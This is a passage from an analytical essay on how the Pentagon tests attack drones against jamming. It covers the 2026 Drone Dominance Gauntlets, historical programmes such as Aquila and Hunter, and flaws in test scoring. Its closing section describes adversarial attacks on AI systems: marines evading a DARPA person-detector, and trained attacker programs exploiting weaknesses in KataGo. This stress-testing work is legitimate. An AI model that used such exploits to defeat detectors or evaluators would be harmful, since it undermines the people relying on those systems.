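The first Gauntlet ran from mid-February to early March 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia. The Pentagon invited 25 firms, though the published results list 26. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the military operators had two hours of training on each unfamiliar drone. They then had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several at once. Another mission took place in an urban area, where walls could block the radio link. The firms' own pilots could also fly a strike with a live warhead.

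The scored missions did not include jamming. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes the long-distance mission as taking place "in a non-jamming environment", and Inside Unmanned Systems adds that the first phase explicitly left out resistance to counter-drone measures. The drones did have to fly under Georgia pines, which weakened their radio signals. This was an accident of the site, but it usefully exposed the kind of weak radio link that had troubled the Uran-9. It did not test the drones against an opponent searching for their frequencies.

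The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that runs the programme, later said that only 24 percent of the drones had reached 10 kilometres. No jammer was present, so the causes must have been things like short range, weak radios and inexperienced pilots.

Metz, the programme's manager, said in an interview reported in Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that about 60 operators flew roughly 800 sorties and answered questions after each mission. Answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with all the other measurements, so they are a convenient summary of how the drones did at Fort Benning. But operators who had never seen a drone jammed could not judge how it would respond to jamming.

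The British firm Skycutter won with 99.3 points out of 100. Its entry, the Shrike 10 Fiber, was developed with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall. The pilot steers the drone through a 20-kilometre optical cable that unwinds behind it. According to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, the cable counters jamming. It would also have kept the pilot's picture clear under the trees. The Californian firm Neros came second with 87.5 points. The next three firms scored between 77 and 80.3, and the last six winners between 70 and 72.9.

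The top-ranked firm could receive an order for about 2,500 drones and the eleventh an order for 1,500. The twelfth received nothing, so making the cut-off mattered far more than rank among the winners. Metz acknowledged that weather and differences between operators had added noise to the results, but the published scores don't include margins of error. Less than three points separated the sixth firm from the eleventh, and a windy afternoon could plausibly have changed a firm's score by that much.

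The total score combined mission results with the operators' opinions and an assessment of each firm's ability to manufacture. Six firms, including Ukraine's General Cherry, did well in the missions but missed the overall ranking. Officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026) called the ranking a "snapshot" and warned that a capable drone could score below a weaker one that was easier to fly. Rewarding ease of use is reasonable for an army that must train thousands of pilots, but it means a high score does not predict success in combat.

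### Fort Carson, with a Ukrainian opponent

In June, 49 companies brought 79 systems to a qualifying trial at Camp Grayling, Michigan. Each company supplied 20 drones and used its own pilots. IDGA's *Drone Dominance Program Explained* (2026) reports that 19 companies advanced to the second Gauntlet, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August.

Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt of the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges, had explained the plan at a trade show. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, finalists had to deliver 120 drones at least two weeks before the trial or face disqualification. Military operators would then practise for four days instead of two hours. One competition, later named deep strike, called for attacks at about 20 kilometres. The other, close quarters battle, involved buildings, trenches and thick vegetation within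 2 kilometres. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* (2026) adds that the plan included moving targets, night missions and continuous electronic warfare.

In September, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that the operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models. DIU announced that all 11 models in the long-distance trial had reached 15 kilometres, whereas 24 percent had reached 10 kilometres at Fort Benning.

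The two figures may not count the same thing, so the improvement may not be as enormous as it sounds. If the 24 percent refers to individual flights, the comparison shows very little, because a model has to reach the mark only once to be among the 11. A model with a 24 percent chance per flight would have a 99.6 percent chance (1 − 0.76^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. All 11 models would then probably reach the mark even without any improvement.

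If the figure instead refers to models, it fits 6 of the 25 invited firms exactly. A rise from 6 in 25 to 11 in 11 is too large to be chance, but part of it would still come from the qualifier, which removed the weaker entries in June. DIU did not say how many drones reached the planned 20 kilometres or how many hit their targets. Without the number of attempts, including failed launches, nobody can calculate a hit rate from the published results.

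Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian manufacturer of electronic warfare equipment, provided much of the opposition. According to the company's account in *Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Systems from Phantom Defense Tested in USA* (Safronov, 2026), it brought Specter jammers in several sizes, from compact sets that mobile teams use near the front to a larger one for protecting headquarters. It also brought Streamhunter, a receiver that intercepts the video a drone sends to its pilot, so defenders can see where the pilot is flying it. A control system detected and classified the drones, directed the jammers at them and checked whether the jamming had worked.

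Phantom said that "not a single radio-controlled platform" got through without being affected. The interference hit the control link in some cases and the video or another part of the radio connection in others. A pilot may lose the picture for two seconds and still hit the target, so Phantom's claim and DIU's statement about the 15 kilometres could both be true. Each also had an interest in its own version, since Phantom sells jammers and DIU wanted to show that American drones were improving. The results for individual models under jamming are not public.

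Phantom's claim doesn't cover drones controlled through fiber-optic cables. The jamming was also weaker or narrower than it would be in a war, because the company faced strict limits on the frequencies it could use.

### Whether the jammers could adapt

It is not publicly known whether Phantom's team could change its methods during the trial. Burkardt said that the evaluation would be "dynamic rather than scripted", with military personnel writing the scenarios, but that describes the missions, which could vary even if the team transmitted the same jamming signal all week. Metz had promised that Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, would run an opposing team with several layers of defence, including heavy jamming and the denial of satellite navigation, but he did not say how much freedom the team would have.

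Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers*, credits Phantom with building the counter-drone environment and playing the enemy. That could mean Phantom set up a fixed set of jammers that every competitor had to fly through, or that its team recorded a drone's frequencies one day and had a better jammer ready the next. Some adaptation was possible, because operators could see in the control system whether each countermeasure had worked. However, the frequency limits would have prohibited some of the changes that a Russian unit could make.

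The organisers of a competition also have a reason to forbid the jamming team from adapting. If the team learns from every flight, the last firm to fly faces a more skilful enemy than the first, and may lose an order worth tens of millions of dollars because of its place in the schedule. Using the same jamming for every firm makes the ranking fairer, but it measures resistance to one opponent at one moment, a test that Excalibur would have passed in early 2023.

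The organisers could avoid this problem by scoring the drones against fixed jamming, then giving the opposing team a few days to try to defeat the winners before the Pentagon decides how large its orders will be. The opposing team would prepare equally for each winner, and the second result would show how quickly each drone loses its advantage. Nothing published suggests that the second Gauntlet had such a stage.

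Another American exercise gave one side more freedom to choose its methods. In Operation Clear Horizon, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, special operators attacked counter-drone troops with many kinds of drones, several of them resistant to jamming. They based the attack on what they had learned in Eastern Europe from the war in Ukraine. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the task force, told Defense One (2026) that the exercise had helped it set its priorities. The exercise tested the defenders, and the attackers had no commercial ranking at stake.

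### Comparing the two rankings

Nine firms won places in the second Gauntlet. Three of them had won orders in the first, three had competed without winning, and three were new.

| Firm | First Gauntlet | Deep strike | Close quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neros | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Skycutter | 1st | 4th | Competed, not placed |
| ModalAI | Won an order | Did not compete | 5th |
| Swarm Defense Technologies | No order | 5th | Did not compete |
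| XTEND Reality | No order | Did not compete | 3rd |
| Vector | No order | Did not compete | 4th |
| Perennial Autonomy | Did not compete | 1st | Did not compete |
| Hyperscale | Did not compete | 2nd | Did not compete |
| ORQA US | Did not compete | Competed, not placed | 2nd |

Auterion, Griffon Aerospace, Ascent AeroSystems and Ukrainian Defense Drones, which had also won at Fort Benning, flew at Fort Carson but did not place. The other four Fort Benning winners, including third-placed Napatree, do not appear among the finalists. They may have failed the qualifier, missed the delivery deadline or decided not to enter.

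Jamming may not explain the change in the ranking. Before the trial, Inside Unmanned Systems had said that electronic warfare might reshuffle the ranking or could simply strengthen the lead of drones on cables. Skycutter's fall is surprising if it used a cable again, because a jammer cannot interrupt one. Distance may have been a reason, since a 20-kilometre cable leaves no slack for a detour on a 20-kilometre mission. A cable can also catch on a door frame inside a building. Skycutter may also have changed its drone, because the Pentagon now excluded Chinese motors and batteries and required a second means of communication on every drone with a cable.

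These results don't isolate the effect of jamming because too much else changed at the same time. The operators had more training, the targets moved, some missions took place at night, and several strong competitors were new. The points may also have measured different qualities. To isolate the effect, testers would have to fly the same models on the same course with the jammers switched on and off in random order, and compare how much each model's score fell.

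The rankings do at least suggest that Neros's success was not luck, since it finished in the top three in all three competitions, which had different missions, operators and conditions. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, reports that its Archer AI drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. This could help when a jammer cuts the link near the target, as with the HX-2. But the scores don't show whether Neros placed well because of this software or because of good pilots, radios and batteries.

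Of about 60,000 drones, the Pentagon ordered 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial. Missing the cut-off now cost a company more than it had at Fort Benning. Under the plan published in the spring, the fifth-place company in the long-distance competition would receive an order for 4,000 drones worth up to $22 million, at a maximum of $5,500 each, and the sixth-place company would receive no order.

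### Late deliveries

The ranking also had to predict which firms could build drones in quantity, which is easier to check. The winners at Fort Benning were supposed to deliver half of their orders within two and a half months and the rest about ten weeks later. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that by 25 August they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60 percent. Only Neros, Griffon and Ukrainian Defense Drones had delivered everything, and the last of these was still waiting for the Pentagon to inspect its drones.

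Ascent AeroSystems, which the evaluators at Fort Benning had judged the most ready for production, was not among the three. Roblin thinks the most likely cause of the delays is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that American law allows the military to buy. Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year with cheap Chinese components, but the American firms had to buy elsewhere, often from the same suppliers. An assessment of one factory can easily miss this problem, because each firm may have a sound plan that fails when ten competitors order the same motor.

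Officials had expected a shortage and wanted the orders to encourage new suppliers. They also made the second Gauntlet a better test by requiring the 120 drones in advance. Meeting that requirement shows a firm can produce a small batch on time, though filling an order for thousands is much harder.

The delays also matter for jamming. Burkardt said that battlefield experience changes what a drone needs about every 45 days. A drone chosen in March that arrived in late August was more than three of these cycles old, and the trial used to choose it had included no jamming. By then the Pentagon had ordered tens of thousands of drones before testing their resistance to an enemy, much as it had with Hunter.

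The comparison with Hunter has limits, because these drones cost about $5,000 each, the Pentagon can change suppliers every six months, and troops who have never used attack drones need large numbers to train with. Burkardt said the programme had been glad to accept a "60 percent solution" and leave the remaining problems for later. This policy is sound for supplying drones for training and for building up an industry. It becomes dangerous if a commander takes a drone's place in the first ranking as evidence that it will work against Russian or Chinese jammers.

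### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets a higher standard than ranking well. The January 2023 version requires realistic developmental and operational tests to establish that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If engineers change a weapon after its first operational test, the changes need testing too.

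The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that completes its dive alone after the pilot has chosen a vehicle fits this definition. The directive exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, and this exemption probably covers a drone that a pilot steers over a cable all the way to the target. As the competitors add software for the last stretch of the flight, more of their drones will come under the testing requirement.

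The Fort Carson trial came much closer to this standard than the Fort Benning trial because an opposing team was trying to stop the drones. Whether it met the standard depends on whether that team adapted, which is unclear from the published accounts. A fixed jammer is arguably a realistic countermeasure, but it is not an adaptive adversary. The directive does not specify how many times testers must let the opponent respond, so an official could accept a single week of constant jamming without clearly breaking the rule.

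The operational test office also has a role in judging these tests. Congress created it in 1983 to be independent of the people buying weapons. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support. He argued in a memo that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

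Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision "reckless and damaging". He warned that such a small staff might not be able to oversee important programmes and that troops could receive weapons with undiscovered flaws. Hegseth's cuts reduced the staff without creating a faster form of independent review. He did have a point about speed, since a test report that takes two years is of little use for a drone that changes every two months.

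DIU and the Test Resource Management Center administer the Gauntlets, and the public accounts do not mention a role for the test office. DIU helps run the trials, manages the purchases and announces how much the drones have improved. It has been fairly open, with a public ranking and a public record of deliveries. But an independent tester would be expected to check claims like its comparison of 24 percent with 11 out of 11.

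### Finding somewhere to jam

Realistic jamming is allowed only in certain places, so in late June 2025 DIU brought five companies to a range near Fort Wainwright, Alaska, to fly drones and radios against simulated electronic warfare. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. They had trouble following routes and keeping track of targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature. Several improved during the four-day event, as DIU had hoped.

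DIU then set up a task force, the Range Strike Group, to find out what prevented more tests of this kind. Small companies rarely have access to military ranges. Tests that interfere with GPS or radio signals may also need approval under Pentagon rules and from the agencies that regulate aviation and communications.

The reason for caution is that an airliner at 10,000 metres has a direct line of sight to transmitters on the ground up to about 400 kilometres away, so a jammer strong enough to disrupt drones over a wide area may also reach aircraft far outside the test range. Testing in remote places such as Alaska reduces the problem. Low power, directional antennas and hills help too, but they make the jamming less like a Russian brigade's.

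The restrictions apply to the drones as well as the jammers. Burkardt said that ranges limit drones' use of frequency hopping, one of the main ways they escape jamming. A trial may therefore test a weakened drone against a weakened jammer, and nobody can tell from the result which of them the rules hurt more. In the spring of 2026 he expected these constraints to continue and could not say when they would be resolved. Phantom's complaint about Fort Carson suggests that the Pentagon had not found a solution by August.

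The third Gauntlet should start in the spring of 2027, after an additional trial of reusable bomber drones that was due to begin in October 2026. The Pentagon has already issued and revised its request for the third phase, according to *Drone Dominance*, a page maintained by NSTXL, the consortium that handles the applications. The missions are again deep strike and close quarters battle. According to earlier programme documents, the last two phases were to include stronger denial of communications and navigation, extreme temperatures, high altitudes and single operators controlling several drones.

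Phantom has been invited to further tests in the programme. If it returns in the spring, its engineers will have had more than six months to study the signals they recorded at Fort Carson, and the drone makers will have had just as long to respond to the jammers.

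## Why the tests missed the failures and what led to abandonment

The Pentagon added jammers to its drone trials only after it had ordered thousands of drones without testing them against jamming. Earlier buyers had left other things out of their trials, such as buildings, air defences or the equipment that troops would actually receive. The table covers the main cases and includes the Excalibur shell for comparison.

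| Case | What testers tried | What the test left out | What failed | Did an enemy cause it? | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila | 105 scored flights in Texas | Air defences in the score, European terrain | Launches and target detection | No | The Army and Congress | Cancelled |
| Hunter | Small user test | Enemy fire, the production version | Engines, servos, video relay | No | Pentagon acquisition chief | Orders ended, seven systems repaired and used |
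| SWORDS | Accuracy, safety, some jamming | How often it moved without a command | Control of its movements | No | US Army | Kept behind sandbags, no more bought |
| Uran-9 | Driving and firing in an open field | Buildings | Radio link, sights, suspension | Not as far as is known | Russian defence ministry | Adopted, no verified use in Ukraine |
| Watchkeeper | Safe flight, finding tanks | Survival against air defences | Reliability | No | British ministers | Retirement due in March 2027 |
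| First Ghost | Company tests | Not published | Flight under jamming | Yes, mainly | Anduril | Redesigned as Ghost X |
| Altius | Company tests | Not published | Links and accuracy | Probably in part | Ukraine's SBU | SBU stopped, other buyers went on |
| HX-2 | Strikes on test ranges | Conditions and equipment at the front | Launches, software, links | In part | Ukraine and Germany | Reported pause in orders, then wider use |
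| First Gauntlet | Strikes on a test range | Jamming | No combat record yet | No | Pentagon | Bought, jamming added to the next trial |
| Excalibur | Live firings | Jamming that Russia developed later | Satellite guidance | Yes, by adapting | Ukrainian gunners, then the US | Ended in Ukraine, kept elsewhere |

Excalibur is the only clear case of adaptation, because the same shell hit more than half its targets at first and fewer than a tenth some months later. Russian jamming also defeated the first Ghosts and probably many of the Altius drones, but nobody has shown that Russia changed its jammers specifically to defeat them. Testing the drones against jammers already in use might have exposed this weakness. The HX-2 is a mixed case, since Russian jammers cut some of its links but did not cause its catapult problems.

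Most of these decisions to stop had little to do with a clever opponent. Aquila, SWORDS and the Uran-9 were unreliable or poorly designed, and similar problems caused Hunter's crashes before 1996 and Watchkeeper's crashes. Serbian forces did adapt to Hunter in 1999, but the Pentagon had already stopped buying it, and the Army kept flying it. Watchkeeper was retired partly in response to an enemy it had never faced. Ordinary troops would have found most of the faults if they had used the delivered equipment for long enough in the right terrain.

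### An enemy who is missing or never changes

In its 1988 audit of six American weapons, GAO had enough information on five to compare the enemy in the test with the one the Pentagon expected to fight. In all five tests, the stand-in forces were less advanced than Soviet ones, too few, or absent for all or part of the trial. GAO did not pick the six weapons at random or ask the Pentagon for formal comments, so the audit suggests the problem was common but doesn't reliably show how common.

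The Aquila's crews knew when the stand-in air defences left Fort Hood after two weeks. They then switched to heights and search speeds that real air defences would have ruled out, to find more targets. The lack of air defences therefore improved the detection figures as well as the drone's apparent chance of survival.

A separate trial found that both simple and sophisticated countermeasures within Soviet capabilities could defeat the Aquila's laser. The test agency did not combine this finding with the results of the main test, so the 76 percent hit rate for laser-guided shells, which already excluded failed launches, applies only when nobody interferes with the laser. The Army had this evidence and could have included it in the mission score without more test flights.

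The Navy's tests of the Tomahawk cruise missile, another of the six weapons, had a related weakness. The missile navigates by comparing the ground below with stored maps and pictures. Testers often reused pictures that had worked on earlier flights, and a contractor checked every route on a computer beforehand for safety. GAO concluded that this very probably made the results too favourable. In a war, planners would have had to prepare new routes, and the ground might have changed since it was photographed.

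A jammer that transmits the same signal throughout a trial is also predictable, yet the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not rule out such a test. Predictable tests become a bigger problem as drones do more on their own. Human pilots make different mistakes and learn at different speeds, but a hundred drones with the same software may all attack the same kind of decoy until engineers change the program. An opposing team needs time to look for such a decoy, and the test should then measure how long the engineers take to correct the fault.

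### Criteria that do not add up to a mission

The Aquila could have met every criterion for directing ordinary artillery at stationary targets and still failed about six times in seven. The Army started with 17 critical issues, including survival, but cut them to three before the test. Its rules required criteria only for those three. An official of the test agency explained to GAO that "the more hurdles, the more problems."

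The Pentagon's independent test office pointed out that a 50 percent chance of finding a group of targets, followed by a 50 percent chance of hitting one with a laser-guided shell, left a low chance of destroying tanks. According to an Army memo, the office then accepted the low combined chance because each of the two standards looked realistic. It also asked for criteria on survival, but approved the plan without them.

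Scoring each part alone also misses problems in how the parts work together. When equipment outside the Aquila system caused an artillery mission to fail, the testers did not count that mission. GAO judged that over half of the excluded failures were realistic problems that would have ruined the mission in a war. In testimony that September, GAO described tests in which the weapon succeeded but its mission failed.

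Engineers need separate scores to trace a fault, but a commander needs to know how often the whole mission works. When a crew's catapult failed, the HX-2's guidance software could not help them. In 1997 Rodrigues reminded Congress that anyone buying drones also buys computers, radio links, ground stations, launch equipment and a repair network, and should see them work together before production begins.

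### Different drones, better crews and interested scorers

A trial misleads when the system troops later receive differs from the one tested. Some HX-2s reportedly arrived in Ukraine without part of the software that was supposed to protect them from jamming. Hunter seems to have become worse between the trial and production. Rodrigues reported in 1995 that the first production system lost its data link significantly more often than the prototypes had in 1992, and an official said its video was poorer too. Troops had not tried any of the fixes in an operational test. The Pentagon relied on the contractor's estimate that Hunter could operate for the required time between unplanned repairs.

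Test crews may also differ from the soldiers who would use the system in a war. In four of the six cases in the 1988 audit, GAO found that the operators were not typical, mostly because they were more skilled or experienced. Testers called them "golden crews". Manufacturers' staff also did repairs that soldiers would have to do in a war. Helsing's engineers were present when the HX-2 did well in Lithuania, though nobody has published how much they helped.

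At Fort Hood, Lockheed's staff argued for scores that made the Aquila look more reliable, and the Pentagon denied that anything was improper. The Pentagon's inspector general later confirmed that the company's involvement in the test and scoring had been illegal.

Lockheed was not alone in taking a generous view. The Army's test agency used the same detections of moving target groups to calculate three different rates:

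- 23 percent of all the groups in the areas that crews had orders to search
- 31 percent of the groups in the areas that the drone actually searched
- 42 percent of the groups that came within the camera's view.

The agency based its conclusion on the last rate, adjusted it further for search angle, and judged that detection was adequate if crews searched correctly. That rate is useful for deciding whether to improve the camera or the search pattern. But a commander who wants to know whether tanks are coming needs the first rate, because it includes the tanks the drone never flew near.

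Making testers formally independent did not solve the problem. In all six cases, GAO found that the services' test agencies had drawn conclusions that the evidence contradicted or did not fully support. In four, the agencies reported that a weapon had met requirements when it had not. The official who followed the Aquila for the Pentagon's independent test office told GAO that he would "put it in the field tomorrow". His office was not selling the drone, but it had approved the test plan and monitored the test, so it had some reason to consider the test sound.

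### Too few trials, and none after the enemy changed

The Tomahawk's operational evaluation in 1985 consisted of four flights. A missile that failed three times in ten would have a 24 percent chance of completing all four. The Navy's testers reported that four flights were too few for meaningful statistics, but the next round also had only four. The Navy approved full production on 1 September 1987, about three weeks before the last flight of that second round, on the condition that the testers raised no later objection.

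The test office sometimes made small samples sound better than they were. It told Congress that the number of trials for a new scout helicopter was small but adequate. GAO found that there were too few trials to make many of the comparisons with the older helicopter, which were a principal aim of the test.

The Aquila didn't have this problem, since GAO considered its sample adequate. More flights reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct for generous scoring. If the tests leave out enemy action such as jamming, more flights also won't show how the system would perform against it.

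Even a large, honestly run test goes out of date. If drone requirements change about every 45 days, as Burkardt estimated for the Gauntlets, they change about four times between trials held six months apart. In 2021, Britain was still checking Watchkeeper against requirements from 2005.

A small monthly check can detect a large change in performance, while repeating a full operational test every month would be impractical. Suppose a drone used to hit 70 percent of its targets, counting failed launches as misses, and a team flies ten of them each month against the newest jammer it can obtain. If the hit rate hasn't changed, the team will see three hits or fewer only about 1 percent of the time. If the rate has fallen to 6 percent, as one expert reported for Excalibur, the team will almost never see more than three. Ten flights would usually miss a fall from 70 to 60 percent, but a fall that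 small would rarely be a reason to stop using a drone.

### Why an average can choose the wrong drone

Suppose an army compares two attack drones and counts failed launches as misses. System A succeeds 90 percent of the time without jamming and 15 percent of the time with it. System B succeeds 60 percent of the time without jamming and 50 percent with it. If testers jam one flight in five, the averages are:

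A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 15 = 75 percent

B: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 percent

Suppose system A succeeds on 90 percent of flights without jamming and 15 percent with it, while system B succeeds on 60 percent without jamming and 50 percent with it. A does much better in a test without jamming, but B does better against an enemy who always jams. If *q* is the share of flights under jamming, A's success rate is 90 − 75*q* percent and B's is 60 − 10*q* percent, so B is better whenever *q* is above 46 percent.

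The one-in-five share of jamming comes from the testers' schedule. In a war, the enemy decides how often to jam, and can do so after seeing which drone the army has bought. Jamming is usually risky for the enemy because a transmitter reveals its position and may be destroyed. Suppose the enemy would accept that risk only if jamming prevented at least 20 hits in every 100 attacks. Jamming A prevents 75 hits, so the enemy jams it, and A hits in 15 percent of attacks. Jamming B prevents only 10, so the enemy does not jam it, and B hits in 60 percent. The same jamming rate can't be used to average both drones' results, because the choice of drone changes how often the enemy jams.

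A test made up mostly of easy flights also provides little evidence about the hard ones. If each drone flies 25 times, testers jam only five of its flights. With so few jammed flights, A would match or beat B by luck about 18 percent of the time. With 20 jammed flights each, that chance falls to about 1 percent.

Judging each drone by its worst score would correctly choose B against an enemy who can jam everywhere, but the rule is too strict when the enemy cannot. If the enemy can jam only 30 percent of the targets and cannot move its jammers in time, A succeeds 67.5 percent of the time and B 57 percent. An army that owned both drones and knew where the jammers were could send A to the unprotected targets and B to the others, and succeed 78 percent of the time.

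The worst score can also be bad luck. If a drone succeeds half the time under each of five kinds of jamming, and testers fly it four times against each, there is an 85 percent chance that it will succeed once or not at all against at least one kind. A buyer who looked only at the lowest result would usually reject the drone for no good reason.

Judging by the literal worst case would rule out every drone, since an enemy with unlimited guns and jammers could stop them all. The Pentagon's directive sensibly limits the opponent to realistic and practicable countermeasures. A buyer should see the result for each such countermeasure separately, with the number of flights and an estimate of what it would cost the enemy. The choice between A and B then depends on a judgement about the enemy, which intelligence officers can question, instead of on how often the testers happened to switch on a jammer.

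### The case against harsher tests

Safety requirements make some realistic tests impossible. Aviation rules required two aircraft to follow each Tomahawk and keep it in sight, so the Navy could not test the missile at night or in bad weather. The rule was reasonable, because a stray missile could have hit a town. Fort Hood's boundaries kept the Aquila closer to its operators than it would be in a war, which made the radio link easier to maintain and left more time to search. The Army could have used a bigger range, but it would still have had to keep the drone within its boundaries.

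Radio rules limit tests of jamming in a similar way, as Phantom Defense found at Fort Carson. Engineers can feed a jamming signal into a receiver through a cable, or put the whole drone in a shielded room, so that the signal doesn't reach an airliner. This tests the radio well, but it shows little about how a crew would decide what to do when the picture disappears behind a hill.

Secrecy is another objection to testing drones against jammers and publishing the results. A hostile observer near a test range could record how a jammer works and how the drone responds, and an enemy who read a public list of failures under each kind of jamming would know which jammer to build. In 1988 GAO issued a classified version of its audit and a public version with the classified details removed. That is a reasonable compromise for a government buying its own weapons, but it is less helpful to a foreign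 buyer such as Taiwan, which may have to rely on whatever the manufacturer and the American government choose to share.

Harsh tests also take time and money. According to GAO, the Pentagon wanted to modify the independent test office's practices in 1997 for this reason. The strength of this objection depends largely on the weapon's price. At $5,500 each, the 120 drones that a firm had to supply for the second Gauntlet would cost $660,000, or 3 percent of a $22 million order. Losing 20 Aquilas in a test would have cost $36 million. The Pentagon would have to pay for the range, troops and jammers in either case, but the cost of losing cheap drones doesn't justify an easy test.

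A more serious worry is that harsh tests could end programs whose faults engineers could repair. Hunter became useful after its worst faults had ended the purchase, and soldiers reported much better results with the HX-2 after its bad start. Almost any new weapon will fail a demanding test if it comes early enough, so treating one result as final is risky. Predator's icing trouble over Bosnia, by contrast, led to a repair. If a buyer considers only full production or cancellation, everyone who wants the weapon has a reason to argue for an easy test. Testers can be much stricter if a failure leads first to a repair and a second trial.

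Testing late also wastes money. In 1999 Rodrigues counted nine drone programmes that the Pentagon had started since the Vietnam War and later cancelled, after spending $4 billion on them. Better tests could have stopped some of these programmes sooner, but they would not have saved all the money, since some programmes might have been worth starting and failed for other reasons.

In 1988, GAO accepted that time, money and safety make some test limits unavoidable, but it knew of no reason why testers should not report those limits completely and accurately. Doing so takes little effort and answers most of the objections. The Navy, for example, could tell Congress that nobody knew how well the Tomahawk worked at night because the Navy could not fly it then.

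### Why some failures ended programmes and others did not

A bad result seldom stopped a programme by itself. Russia adopted the Uran-9 nine months after one of its own researchers described the failures in Syria. For three of the six weapons in the 1988 audit, GAO found no sign that the Pentagon's test office had changed the production decision. The office had no say in the Aquila's cancellation, which GAO called "an Army budgeting decision".

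Independent evidence had more effect when officials had decided in advance how to act on it. Congress had already tied the Aquila's production money to its test criteria. The price limit the Pentagon had set for the stealthy DarkStar drone helped end that project early. Germany's attack drone contracts include termination criteria. Such rules work best if officials write them before the manufacturer has factory jobs to protect.

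Abandoning a system is easier when officials believe they have an alternative, even if that alternative is not good. The Pentagon's advisers thought other drones could replace Hunter, but those drones turned out not to be good substitutes. The SBU had plenty of Ukrainian drones to use instead of Altius. British ministers, by contrast, announced Watchkeeper's retirement without a replacement ready, and then had to keep it flying for two more years.

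Money already spent has the opposite effect. By 1982, according to Rodrigues, the Aquila's development cost had grown from $123 million to almost five times as much, and the schedule had slipped by 27 months. The Army continued for another five years, until it had spent about $1 billion and expected to need $1.1 billion more for production. It could not recover the money already spent, so the sensible question was whether the aircraft were worth the production cost. SWORDS, by contrast, had cost only a few million dollars, and the Army let it lapse without formally cancelling it.

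Past spending can still be a good reason to keep equipment. The Pentagon owned seven Hunter systems in 1996, so the Army could repair and use them for much less than the price of new ones. That was a much better argument than the one for ordering four more to keep a factory busy.

The last condition is that users are free to refuse a system, which American naval commanders were not. In December 1995 Rodrigues reported that the Pentagon was still developing a version of Hunter for amphibious assault ships, although fleet commanders did not want it on board. They doubted its record and were short of deck space. The ship version ended only when the Pentagon gave up the whole Hunter purchase the next month.

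Ukrainian users had more choice. Gunners could go back to ordinary shells, and the SBU could stop flying Altius without asking the American government that had paid for it. Germany reportedly made further HX-2 orders depend on Ukraine's interest. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, Helsing said Ukraine had added the drone to its army's central ordering system and that several hundred were arriving each month. Repeat orders from units that can choose something else would be good evidence that a drone works, though a unit may be less demanding when another country is paying.

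Users can also give up too soon. If crews try a weapon only three times, as LaPlante of the Pentagon described, a drone that hits half its targets will miss all three times for one crew in eight, and that crew will discard a weapon that works well for others. An army can avoid this by collecting results from many crews, including failed launches, before deciding whether they should all abandon the weapon.

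## What the cases imply for testing AI systems before release

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre describes how US marines evaded an AI system built to detect people. The system came from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Business Insider reports that engineers spent six days training the system with a team of marines. Eight marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree.

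The system had learned to detect people walking, so the marines avoided looking like walkers. They had probably helped train it, so they had a good idea of what its training data did and did not include.

This story is an anecdote that HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* traces to one source, whom it can identify only as "Phil". WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) reports a week of training and 300 yards of somersaults. The press accounts describe how five of the eight marines approached, but not how often the detector found marines who walked normally. The story therefore illustrates a kind of failure but doesn't show how common it is. Researchers have measured a similar failure much more carefully in the board game Go.

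### Go programs that lose to a weak player

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human player. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could look up how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position but could not see the weights, the numbers that define the network. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

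The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the same attacker lost all 1,000 of its games. Another attacker, trained against the repaired program, found an unrelated weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before the capture.

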